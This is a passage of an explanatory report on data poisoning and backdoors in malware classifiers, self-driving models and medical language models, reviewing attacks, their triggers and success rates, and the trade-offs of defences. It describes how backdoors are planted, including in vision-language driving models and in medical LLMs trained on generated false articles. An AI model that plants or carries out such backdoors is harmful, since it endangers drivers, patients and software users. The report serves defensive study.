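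Outsiders could plausibly get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal, but this has not been shown. The danger that they will get harmless software labelled malicious is real. Neither team showed that a company had trained on such labels. The evidence is less reassuring for a company that takes its labels from one engine, even its own, because an attacker then only has to stop that one engine from flagging the malware. When Yang and colleagues used Microsoft Defender as the only source of labels and planted 100 copies per target, the classifiers passed 98% of the targeted malware as harmless.

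## Defences and what they cost

A company that trains on outside files can check where they came from, remove those that look out of place, limit how much a few files can influence the model, or test the finished model for a backdoor. It can also rely on the rest of its product to stop malware that a poisoned classifier lets through. All of these defences have drawbacks, usually the loss of genuine files, lower accuracy or more work for analysts.

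### Where a file came from

The most direct defence is to train only on goodware from known sources. Tian and colleagues concluded that companies may have to risk using other sources anyway, because modern models need so much data. A looser rule is to train only on files that the company has also seen on its customers' computers. That would have excluded all of the roughly 2,300 crafted files that someone sent to Microsoft in 2013. But van Liebergen and colleagues found that under 2% of the files flagged on VirusTotal appeared in one vendor's telemetry, so the rule would also exclude nearly all of that malware.

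The company could apply the rule to goodware alone, since a clean-label attacker plants only harmless programs. An attacker might respond by installing the company's product on a few computers and running the planted programs there. Batchelder and Jia also worried that fake telemetry could give a file a false reputation. They looked at the one in 100,000 computers that reported to Microsoft through Tor. These seemed to be infected four times as often as other machines but sent junk reports at a tenth of the usual rate. They found no faked reports.

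By October 2013 Microsoft had made several changes in response to the attacks:

- Its system now detected crafted harmless files automatically and blocked them only with signatures for individual files, not with the broader kind that had hit the printer installer.
- The signatures for individual files now required a match with the file's SHA-1 hash, a long fingerprint, instead of a short checksum.
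- Companies that shared files had to attest where the files came from.
- Microsoft's automated rules stopped giving a file "credit" for other companies' detections.

Exact-match signatures are safer but less useful. Each one blocks a single file, so a criminal can evade it by changing one byte, and the defender then needs a new signature. A company that ignores other companies' detections also has to do more of the analysis itself.

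There is little evidence of how well these measures worked. Batchelder and Jia gave their talk while crafted files were still arriving, so they could describe what Microsoft had changed but not what happened afterwards. AVG's former technology chief and other security executives told Reuters in 2015 that the problem had eased. These are companies' own assessments, without figures, and the problem may have eased because the attackers lost interest.

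In the label-spoofing experiments of 2025 and 2026, many engines still flagged harmless programs after small alterations, so part of the problem remains. Microsoft's main fix may still work, because an exact-match signature would flag the altered copy and leave the original alone. But the fix doesn't carry over to a classifier, which may well flag the original too if it trains on the altered copy labelled as malicious.

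### Removing files that look out of place

A company that can't trust its sources can look for planted files in the training set. Severi and colleagues tested three such filters on EMBER, with 6,000 planted files and triggers made from the 17 features they could edit. They assumed the defender knew the attacker would use influential features, and ran each filter on only the 32 most important features.

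An isolation forest repeatedly splits the files at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate each file from the rest. Unusual files take fewer splits. The clustering filter looks for tight groups, because files with the same trigger should sit close together. The spectral filter finds the direction along which the goodware varies most and removes the 15% of files that lie farthest along it. The table gives the results for the tree model.

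| Filter | Trigger | Planted files removed | Good files removed | Triggered malware detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Sparse, rarest values | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59%, 99% |
| Isolation forest | Blended | 204 | 8,927 | 83%, 84% |
| Clustering | Sparse, rarest values | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59%, 74% |
| Clustering | Blended | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83%, 84% |
| Spectral | Sparse, rarest values | 962 | 45,000 | 59%, 71% |
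| Spectral | Blended | 328 | 45,000 | 83%, 79% |

The isolation forest defeated the sparse trigger completely. Files with that trigger have rare values in several of the 32 features at once, so a few random splits separate them from the rest. Files with the blended trigger share their values with many genuine programs. The isolation forest removed 3.4% of these planted files and about 3% of the genuine goodware, so it did hardly better than picking files at random.

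The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of filter. When Severi and colleagues ran the isolation forest on all of EMBER's features, it found only about 1% of the planted files, probably because most of the random splits fell on features the attacker had not touched. Using all the features for PDF files and Android apps, it found 12.5% of the planted PDFs and none of the planted apps. A defender who guesses wrongly about which features the attacker will use could lose most of the filter's benefit.

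The filter that worked against the sparse trigger also removed almost 4% of the goodware. These genuine files made up about 65% of everything it removed, and they were the more unusual programs that companies use public feeds to find. The clustering filter discarded far more of the goodware, more than a third, because genuine programs also form tight groups.

Utomo and colleagues repeated the isolation-forest test in 2026 on both the old EMBER data and EMBER2024. The filter again found essentially all the files with the two sparse triggers and at most 3% of those with the blended one. The blended trigger had been weak before, but when planted in goodware that resembled malware, it got 87% of triggered malware past the classifier on the old data and 72% on the new. Another trigger, which sets each feature to a value near the top of its normal range, succeeded 93–94% of the time. The filter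 found 6% of the files with that trigger on the old data and 29% on the new.

Planted files are also hard to find when there are few of them. Tian and colleagues tried eight existing defences against their own attack, which used 30 planted files on EMBER and 100 on Drebin. Five did not work, including the isolation forest. They suspected that most of the eight failed because they were designed for images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, or for attacks with false labels.

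*Make Data Reliable* (2022) removes files more selectively. It uses SHAP, the method with which Severi and colleagues chose their triggers, to pick out suspicious files, then identifies the pattern they share and deletes only the files that carry it. In tests on two datasets with several kinds of attack, this removed over 99% of the planted files and fewer than 0.1% of the good ones. Few good files were lost because deleting by pattern spares programs that are merely odd. With a blended trigger, though, the loss depends on how many genuine programs share the pattern. In EMBER, 0.1% of the 300,000 harmless files is 300, but some blended triggers have thousands of genuine neighbours. The method also needs a trigger to look for, so it would not help against label spoofing aimed at one program.

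### Asking several models before accepting a file

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tests a filter that examines each file before it enters the training set. The attacker plants malware that the company wrongly labels benign. To make such malware, the researchers took entries from harmless programs' lists of imported functions, whole sections of those programs, or both, and added them to malicious programs. They then added the files to the company's training data with the false label and retrained its tree model. The experiment used 12,500 files and a single round of retraining.

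The lightest alteration did the most damage. When 2.85% of the training data consisted of planted files with two added import entries each, the share of malware the model detected fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. Heavier alterations, at poisoning rates of 5–7%, lowered it only to about 93%. Performance stayed stable when the same files carried their correct labels, so the false labels caused the harm. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly altered files did more damage because they lie closer to the boundary between the two classes.

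Their other figures suggest that the model had lost less than this implies. Its false-positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the score a file needed to count as malware rose from 0.60 to 0.79. A standard measure of how well a model ranks malware above benign files stayed at 0.992, to three decimal places. The poisoned model could apparently still tell the two classes apart, but it was using a stricter cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off to keep false positives low, and malware falsely labelled benign counts as a false positive whenever the model gives it a high score. Such files would therefore push the cut-off up, and lightly altered malware would have the largest effect. If that is what happened, a company could undo much of the damage by setting the cut-off on a small collection of files it had checked itself.

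The filter consists of three models. One examines a file's byte values, another its text and imported libraries, and the third its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three agree. The filter rejected 95.6% of the most heavily altered files. Dolejš and colleagues emphasise this figure, but those files were not the ones that hurt detection most. They do say that the structural model also easily spots added import entries.

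| Model in the filter | Ordinary malware detected | Heavily altered malware stopped | Goodware wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte values | 94.4% | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| Text and libraries | 89.2% | 18.4% | 7.6% |
| Structure | 93.3% | 94.2% | 4.8% |

The alterations fooled two of the three models most of the time, so the structural model accounted for nearly all the detections. An attacker who concentrated on altering structure might evade the filter much more often. The filter also kept only 84.5% of the clean data. A company that received a million clean files a day would have to reject about 155,000 of them or send them to analysts.

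The filter works by detecting that the planted files are malware. This would give it no basis for removing the files planted in a clean-label attack, which really are harmless. It is therefore most useful where an attacker can get malware labelled benign, which is difficult on VirusTotal but easier if a company relies on a single engine.

### Limiting what a few files can teach

A company can make the model less sensitive to planted files instead of searching for them. Tian and colleagues had shown that rare feature values let a few files do great damage, so they removed the rare values. They first replaced extreme values with the nearest ordinary one. They then divided features with a very large number of possible values into 100 ranges. If a range held fewer than 8% of the files, they merged it with the neighbouring range that had the more similar mix of malware and goodware. For example,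 if nearly all programs have between zero and four writable sections, a program with 90 no longer stands out.

After this compression, a neural network trained on EMBER still classified 99.2% of ordinary files correctly, and small numbers of planted files no longer created a backdoor, even though the attacker knew about the defence. But when the attacker planted more than 2,000 files, the network detected less than 42% of triggered malware. The compression therefore removed the attack's main advantage, which was needing only 30 files, but did not prevent attacks on the scale that Severi and colleagues had used. The network's false-positive rate was 0.74%, several times what many detection tasks allow.

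The improvement was modest on Android, where each feature is either present or absent. Tian and colleagues could only drop features found in under 1% of Android apps, which left 968 features. A newly discovered dangerous function might be one of those rare features, so a company that dropped them could be slower to learn about new malware.

Another method, DP-SGD, comes from privacy research. At each training step, it limits how much any single file can change the model and adds random noise. It restored detection of triggered malware to 100% on EMBER and 92% on Drebin, without compression. But accuracy on ordinary EMBER files fell to 86%, an error rate of about one file in seven, which is too high for a commercial antivirus product.

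Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. One is Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting scheme that failed against the Bi-Iocane label-spoofing attack. Each planted file falls into only one part of the divided training set, so it can change at most one model's vote. If *a* models vote for the winning verdict and *b* for the other, then *r* planted files cannot change the outcome as long as

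*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*) / 2

With five models, as in the Bi-Iocane test, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against at most two planted files. The researchers planted 100 copies of each target, which is more than the guarantee covers, so the result does not contradict it.

More parts would extend the guarantee but leave each model with less data. To cover a poisoning rate *p* in a training set of *N* files, the company needs more than 2*pN* parts, so each part holds fewer than 1/(2*p*) files. The table shows these limits for attacks on EMBER's 600,000 files.

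| Attack to be covered | Share of training set | Most files each model could train on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 planted files, as in Tian and colleagues | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1,500 planted files, as in Severi and colleagues | 0.25% | 200 |
| 6,000 planted files, as in Severi and colleagues | 1% | 50 |

These limits do not depend on *N*. A company with 100 million files could train more models, but each model could still use no more files if the company wanted protection against the same poisoning rate. The limits are also best cases, because they assume that all the models agree. A guarantee against a few dozen poisoned files in a training set the size of EMBER may be practical, but models each trained on only 50 programs would be of little use.

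### Testing the finished model

A company can also train on all the data and then check the finished model for a backdoor. One tool, MNTD, is trained on many clean and poisoned models to distinguish between them. Tian and colleagues found that it identified poisoned EMBER networks with 84% accuracy, provided it was given the 35 features an attacker could edit. On Drebin its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. Even when MNTD correctly flags a model, it doesn't identify which files to remove.

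Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger by looking for the smallest change that makes a model switch its verdict, because a backdoor should make an unusually small change sufficient. It did not work on the original EMBER data, but after Tian and colleagues compressed the features, it recovered 6 of the trigger's 16 features and wrongly added 3 others. The researchers put these nine features into 6,000 correctly labelled malware samples and trained the network further on 60,000 clean files that included these samples. Detection of triggered malware rose to 97%, and accuracy on ordinary files remained at 98.7%. The repair needs a large set of files that a security company trusts. Severi and colleagues argue that such companies often have trusted internal data, though perhaps not this much.

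Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, assume that the model is already poisoned and check each file it judges. They add increasing amounts of random noise to the file's features and measure how much the model's score changes. If the file's benign verdict depends on a trigger, noise that damages the trigger should change the score sharply. The score should change less for unfamiliar new software, and least for ordinary files. Yudin and colleagues call their results on network traffic and Android malware preliminary, but report that the test separated poisoned files from new software better than existing methods did. The noise has to be strong enough to damage the trigger without disturbing every file. The model also has to score each file many times, which would slow down a check that customers expect to finish before a program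 opens.

### Does retraining wash poison out?

Whether regular retraining removes a backdoor depends on what happens to the old data.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, studied image classifiers that their owners update by fine-tuning, or further training on new data alone. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once and then stopped. Over the following updates, with clean images that gradually changed in angle or colour, all three types of backdoor they tested faded while ordinary accuracy held up. Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified class of models, that the number of training steps needed to get within a distance ε of a clean model is at most of the order of

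αγ / (ε(ασ₁ + (1 − α)σ₂))

where α is the poisoning rate and the other symbols are constants that describe the shape of the training problem. When α is small, the number is roughly proportional to it, so a backdoor from a 1% attack takes about ten times as long to remove as one from a 0.1% attack. Larger training steps speed up the forgetting. An attacker who keeps planting files can make the backdoor last longer.

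Relying on this for malware would be unwise. Tian and colleagues found that further training on clean files removed their backdoor only when they included the recovered trigger features. A company that retrains from scratch on everything it has collected will also train on the planted files again each time. New files dilute the poison only if they contain the trigger. In the earlier example of a pattern found in 640 benign and 60 malicious files, another million files without the pattern would leave the benign share at 91%. The company would need 580 more malicious files with the pattern to bring that share to half. These might come from the attacker's own malware, once analysts had caught enough of it.

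Retraining can also let poison in. Many researchers recommend using a drift detector, a tool that picks out files unlike those in the training set, so that analysts can label them and add them to the next version. Such a tool may select an attacker's unusual goodware. Yudin and colleagues point out that detectors based on a model's error rate may instead miss planted files, because correctly labelled ones may cause no errors. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites evidence that training on selected files can instead reduce poisoning, and reports that its own system copes well with wrong labels. But the paper did not test deliberate attacks, and tolerance of accidental errors was a poor guide to safety in the worm detectors of 2006.

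A drift detector can still make an attacker's job harder after the model has been poisoned. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a neural-network classifier and a drift detector together, using Windows programs and Android apps. Analysts inspected the 500 files that the detector ranked as most unusual in a month's collection. To succeed, malware had to pass the classifier and stay off that list. The attacker knew 10% of the training data and could plant only correctly labelled harmless files.

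Planting more files sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. One of the detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. CADE treats a file as familiar if those numbers place it near the centre of the malware or the goodware. Planted files with the same trigger crowd together near the centre of the goodware. The autoencoder can't reconstruct them accurately unless their numbers differ, so training moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look unfamiliar.

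The effect depends on the size of the autoencoder and how the attacker designs the trigger. The small autoencoder reduces each Windows program to 8 numbers. When the attacker had designed the trigger with a similar network, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of triggered malware from the centre of the goodware, from 1.15 to 2.33. When the attacker had used an ordinary classifier instead, the distance hardly changed. With a larger autoencoder, the distance showed no clear trend up to 500 planted files. A company therefore could not assume that its drift detector would protect it in this way.

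Much of the success in this study also came from evasion rather than poisoning. The strongest triggers got 96–100% of Windows malware past the classifier before the researchers had poisoned the training data, so poisoning could add almost nothing. Poisoning made more difference with a weaker trigger on Android, where it raised the success rate against the classifier alone from about 72% to 87%.

The detector's protection depends on people inspecting the files it lists. The 500 inspected files were 8% of the month's Windows programs and 12% of the Android apps. Inspecting 8% of the files VirusTotal receives would take analysts through about 80,000 files a day. A company with fewer analysts would have to use a shorter list, which would miss more of the triggered malware.

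### The rest of the product

Batchelder and Jia listed three standard safeguards against false alarms: testing signatures before release, keeping large lists of known harmless files, and monitoring customers' computers for mistakes. These did not stop the printer incident, but Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours. A list of known harmless files would protect a popular program such as TikTok from the targeted attack that Lan and colleagues simulated, whatever the classifier had learned. It would do less for a small developer whose program is not yet on any list and changes with every release.

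There is no simple way to protect customers from malware that a poisoned classifier passes. Criminals produce new malicious files every day, so a company can't keep a complete list of them, and its product has to detect malware by what it does. The sandbox that Severi and colleagues used still detected most of their altered malware, but it could run each program for two minutes on a machine that held nothing of value. On a customer's computer, ransomware could begin locking files in that time.

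## Self-driving cars: what has been shown

Driving software also depends on models that learn from labelled examples, mostly camera images and video. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that recognise road signs, detect lane markings and choose a car's next action. They mostly tested these models on stored images or photographs, and many assumed an attacker with far more access than someone uploading files to VirusTotal has. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of a driving system in use on the road.

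### Where the training data comes from

Companies collect much of their driving data with their own vehicles, so a stranger can't simply send them more. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues describe in *BADControl* how an attacker could instead tamper with the recording equipment on a company's test cars, or corrupt data that the company gets from an outside supplier or a shared repository.

Developers commonly pay outside firms to label the lanes, signs and pedestrians in the images. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) assume in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that the attacker is a dishonest labelling firm or data vendor. Such a firm can write false labels directly.

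Researchers and some developers use open datasets too. One, nuScenes, holds 1,000 driving scenes, each filmed by six cameras. Anyone can download it, but only its owners can change the original. An attacker could still publish an altered copy, or a new set of labels for the same images, and hope that a developer uses it.

An attacker may find it easier to publish a whole model. Developers often start from a pretrained vision or language model and train it further on driving data, and sites such as Hugging Face let anyone upload one. The attacker would control all of the model's earlier training, so they wouldn't need to get anything into the car company's own data.

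Volunteers can edit some maps, such as OpenStreetMap. But self-driving cars normally use maps for reference rather than training, so a false entry would count as poisoning only if a company used the map to label its training images.

Finally, an outsider can poison the training data by changing the car's surroundings. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic-light classifier that continues to learn while the car is in use. They showed that someone who controls part of the surroundings can make the classifier less accurate this way. This attack is the closest equivalent to uploading a file to VirusTotal, because the attacker needs no access to the company. It works only if the company trains on data its cars collect in places the attacker can reach.

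### Objects as triggers

An attacker who has poisoned a driving model can activate the backdoor by putting an ordinary object or mark on the road, where the car's camera will record it. This is called a physical backdoor, and the attacker never has to touch the car or break into its software. The trigger has to look innocent but also be rare, or the backdoor will go off by accident and the company may discover it.

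Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first well-known example in *BadNets*. In a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs, they added a sticker the size of a Post-it note to some of the signs and falsely labelled those images. The resulting model classified 90–94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean model's 90%. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

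The attacker in this scenario trains the model and hands it to the victim. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive further training by retraining the last layers of a poisoned model on clean images of Swedish signs. With the sticker present, the new model classified 62% of Swedish signs correctly, compared with 70% for an unpoisoned model. The 25-point drop they emphasise came from a version in which they had also multiplied some of the model's weights by 20, which someone who only plants data can't do.

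### Lane detection

Han and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who adds images to the training set but doesn't control the training or know which kind of lane detector the company will use. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones close together near the lane boundary, one upright and one lying on its side. The researchers found no such arrangement in common traffic datasets.

In the simpler version of the attack, the planted images show the cones and carry false lane markings. The researchers planted 20 to 100 of these images in a training set of 3,626 (0.6% to 2.8%) and trained four different lane detectors. They measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction the detector predicted. Clean models were off by 1–3° when the cones were present. Models trained with 20 planted images were off by 16–25°, and planting 100 made little further difference. A car 20°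 off course at 50 km/h would move sideways nearly five metres per second.

A company that checked its labels by eye might notice the false markings. The second version avoids this by exploiting the way software shrinks images before training. The attacker alters a photograph so that it looks normal at full size but, when shrunk, becomes a different picture that shows the cones and a road bending the other way. The label is correct for the full-size photograph but false for the small one the model trains on. Han and colleagues call this a "clean-annotation" attack, but it works more like label spoofing, because an honest labeller would supply the label that misleads the model. The poisoned detectors were off by 21–35°.

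The team also tested the attack on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into roadside trees. This is the strongest physical evidence among the lane-detection studies, but the researchers gave no success rate for the vehicles. They mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, while their main results are angles measured on test sets of 50 images.

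A fixed arrangement of cones looks different depending on the distance and angle. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, therefore used shapeless spots of mud, on the road or on the camera lens, and reported that these worked much better than earlier triggers. But Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that on complex city scenes the mud spots did no better, and sometimes worse, than their own version of the attack by Han and colleagues.

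Liao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese carmaker Changan, used an image-editing model to paint a realistic patch of mud or a traffic cone where the lane detector was most sensitive. They poisoned 10% of the training images, far more than Han and colleagues, and assumed the attacker had the training data and knew the victim's model. On stored images, the attack with mud worked 66–95% of the time, averaged over the different ways of shifting or hiding the lanes. They then placed real cones on four closed roads and took 100 photographs by day and night. The attack worked on 57% of them. The same type of attack on the same detector worked 74% of the time on stored images with mud.

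Common defences did little. Further training on clean images reduced the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%. Removing most of the neurons in one layer reduced it to 16%, but the detector's accuracy on ordinary roads fell from 74% to 21%. The researchers also used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to look for anything odd in the poisoned images. It detected 6% of the cones and 3% of the mud patches.

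### Models that combine vision and language

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model for difficult decisions. The model receives camera images and a question, such as what the car should do next, and replies in words that other software turns into steering and braking. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, trained such a model to recommend sudden acceleration when it saw a pedestrian holding a red balloon. It did so in 92% of cases with this trigger and 0.3% of cases without it. In their scenario, the attacker supplies the finished model to the car company.

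Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *FIGhost*. Their trigger is a heart drawn on a road sign in fluorescent ink, invisible until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. They poisoned two ordinary sign detectors and two vision-language models, then took 104 phone photographs of real signs from five metres away. Between 94% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the aim. The success rate dropped sharply beyond 20 metres. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because cars act on signs only once they are close. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about a second and a half, so a system that had read a stop sign correctly from further away might already be braking.

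Two other studies poisoned the data used for further training. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added faint reflections to 10% of the images and long, irrelevant openings to the matching answers, aiming to slow the car's decisions by making the model's answers longer. The two models tested produced the planted text in 0% to 46% of cases where a reflection was present, depending on the reflected object and the text. In one example, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. A delay of that size matters only if a car waits for the whole answer before it acts.

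Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a different language, for example Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% of the data poisoned, 75% of attacks on each of two small models succeeded, and with 10% poisoned, all of them did. But averaged over three poisoning rates, graffiti alone succeeded only 30% of the time on one model and 12% on the other, while the foreign-language question alone succeeded 85% and 95% of the time. Someone who paints a wall doesn't choose what language the car's software asks its questions in. Before averaging, the reported success rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the tests may have used as few as 20 examples.

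### Video forecasts and cruise control

Other driving systems use a model that predicts the next few frames of video, so that the car can plan ahead. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned one of these models with clips in which a delivery rider in a yellow helmet approaches the car and then vanishes. The model learned to predict an empty road whenever it saw the rider. A separate planning model, trained only on clean data, then used this forecast to choose the car's path.

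With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider vanished from the forecast and the planner failed to slow down or stop in 86% of the test cases, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. With 2.5% poisoned, the rate was 70%. The backdoor wasn't very selective, since a rider in blue set it off 25% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31%. A company that tested the model on many kinds of cyclist might notice a problem.

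This attack doesn't need false labels from a labelling firm, because a forecasting model learns by comparing its prediction with the rest of the clip. Whoever supplies the video therefore also supplies the right answer. But anyone who watches the clip would easily notice a rider disappearing in the middle of the road, and software could probably detect it too. Shuai and colleagues used stored clips from one front camera and didn't simulate what would happen as the car moved on and received new images.

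Burbano and colleagues attacked cruise control, a much simpler part of the car. It often uses a formula with only a few adjustable numbers, which engineers tune with recorded driving data. Poisoned recordings can lead them to choose settings that work in normal traffic but overreact to a particular rhythm of acceleration and braking. An attacker triggers the overreaction by driving ahead of the victim in that rhythm. In the cruise-control tests, this caused a crash every time with the poisoned controller and never with a clean one. A tool that searches for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials, so ordinary safety tests could miss the backdoor. The researchers also developed a way to tune the controller that prevented the crashes in simulation, even with poisoned data.

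*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) also uses the movements of nearby cars as a trigger. It tests the attack in simulation on a model that handles the whole task of driving.

| Study | Trigger | Training data poisoned | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Sticker on a stop sign | Attacker trains the model | 90–94% success | Stored images, one real sign |
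| Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones | 0.6–2.8% | Direction wrong by 16–26° | Stored images; also two real vehicles, without a success rate |
| Liao and colleagues | Mud | 10% | 66–95% success | Stored images |
| Liao and colleagues | Traffic cone | 10% | 57% success | 100 photographs from closed roads |
| Ni and colleagues | Red balloon | Attacker supplies the model | 92% success | Photographs |
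| Liu and colleagues | Faint reflection | 10% | 0–46% success | Stored images |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fluorescent ink | Attacker trains the model | 94–100% success | 104 photographs of real signs |
| Wang and colleagues | Graffiti and a foreign-language question | 2.5–10% | 75–100% success | Stored images |
| Shuai and colleagues | Rider in a yellow helmet | 2.5–5% | 70–86% success | Stored video |

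The success rates aren't directly comparable because the researchers counted different outcomes as success, and a long-winded answer is much less dangerous than a car that ignores a cyclist.

Research on robots gives another reason to be careful with results from stored images. According to *State Backdoor* (2026), earlier backdoors in robot-control models work poorly in real deployments when the trigger is a visible object, because changes in the surroundings interfere with it. But attackers may need to poison less data than most of the driving studies did. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack on object-handling robots that poisons only 1% of the training data.

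### Attacks that are not poisoning

The best-known attacks on driving systems did not involve training data. UC Irvine (2025) reported that its researchers had used multicoloured stickers on stop and speed-limit signs to make self-driving vehicles miss real signs or detect nonexistent ones. The method resembles the *BadNets* attack, but it is evasion because nobody had tampered with the vehicles' models.

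Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked Tesla's Autopilot. In a summary that Schneier quotes in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, they say they fooled the automatic wipers and lane recognition in the physical world. They also took remote control of the steering through conventional hacking. Tesla questioned whether the attacks were practical, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 159*, which the database has since downgraded from an incident to an "issue".

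In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones along streets in Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones sent the service false live data, not training data. The service was working as designed, and the jam disappeared from the map once the phones were gone.

Stickers are cheap and require no access to training data, so an attacker who just wants to confuse a car has little reason to poison that data. Han and colleagues argue that backdoors are still more practical for attacking lane detection. The patterns needed for evasion often look strange, they say, and a pattern that works on one road may fail on another. A backdoor lets the attacker choose an object that nobody would notice. This advantage is real, but the attacker must first solve the harder problem of getting the planted images into the training set.

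### What lowers the risk and what raises it

Car companies' main protection is their control over data collection, but the size of their datasets also helps. If a company trained on ten million clips, an attacker would have to poison 500,000 of them to reach 5%, and about 55,000 to reach even the lowest rate in the study by Han and colleagues. An attacker with a rare trigger might need fewer, but none of these studies tested an attack on a dataset that large. Some kinds of poisoning also don't work in small amounts. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that one method, which makes training images useless for learning, failed when part of the training set was clean.

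Using several sensors can also limit the damage. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would still detect the cyclist missing from a video forecast, and a separate braking system could respond. Lidar would help less with a misread sign. Extra sensors also might not stop an attack triggered by the movements of other cars, because the lidar would detect those movements too.

The protection is weaker when a company takes a model from elsewhere and trains it further on a small dataset. Yuan and colleagues used only 650 clean images, 5% of which is about 33, to prepare the training data for their vision-language models. The company's control over its own fleet also doesn't keep out a backdoor that is already in the downloaded model. The retraining experiments by Gu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues suggest that some of the backdoor would survive the further training.

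An attacker who tampered with a popular dataset could affect models from several developers at once. One such dataset is nuScenes, and at least three of the studies above used it or labels built on it. Developers could detect changes to the original files by comparing them with the owner's copy, but this wouldn't reveal false labels in a new dataset that someone had built on the same images.

Automatic labelling could let outsiders poison the training data. Suppose a company uses one model to label video from its cars, then trains another model on those labels. A sticker that fools the labelling model would add a false label to the training set, a form of label spoofing. The attacker would only need to put the sticker on a sign that the company's cars were likely to pass. None of these driving studies tested this attack. A company could reduce the risk by comparing the labels with its maps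 or with images of the same sign from other days.

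## Medical AI: what has been shown

Outsiders can reach the training data of some medical AI systems far more easily than that of others. Chatbots that answer health questions learn largely from web pages, which anyone can write. Models that read X-rays or tissue slides learn from patients' scans, which hospital staff collect. Some hospitals jointly train a model without showing each other their patients' records.

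Researchers have poisoned medical language models, scan readers and dosing models in the laboratory. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of the risk, draws on 41 studies and cites no confirmed malicious attack on a system in clinical use. Its eight attack scenarios are hypothetical. Abtahi repeated in Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that the paper does not claim such attacks are happening.

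### Who could plant the data

Anyone who publishes a web page might get false text into a language model's training data, because developers take much of that data from crawls, automated downloads of large parts of the web. Curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research, are harder for strangers to alter but still contain papers that recommend outdated treatments.

Because a stranger can't add a chest X-ray to a hospital's archive, Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders who handle training data as part of their jobs, such as radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators. They also consider tampering with a pretrained model at the company that sells it, which could affect every hospital that adapts the model. When hospitals train a model together, the attacker could be one of the hospitals or someone who has taken over its computers.

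One scenario from Abtahi and colleagues needs no insider. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit doctors over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. AI scribes, programs that turn consultations into written notes, add the false histories to the patients' records, and the hospital later trains its models on them. This is the closest medical equivalent to uploading a file to VirusTotal, but Abtahi and colleagues estimate that recruitment alone would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. Physical examinations and blood tests would contradict many of the scripts.

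### False medical text in a language model

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little false text is needed to make a model less safe. They worked with The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used to train language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications and found more than 14 million mentions of them in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents.

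They then used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write false medical articles, and trained new models on copies of The Pile in which these articles replaced some of the original text. In the first tests, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. These models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful text on other medical topics.

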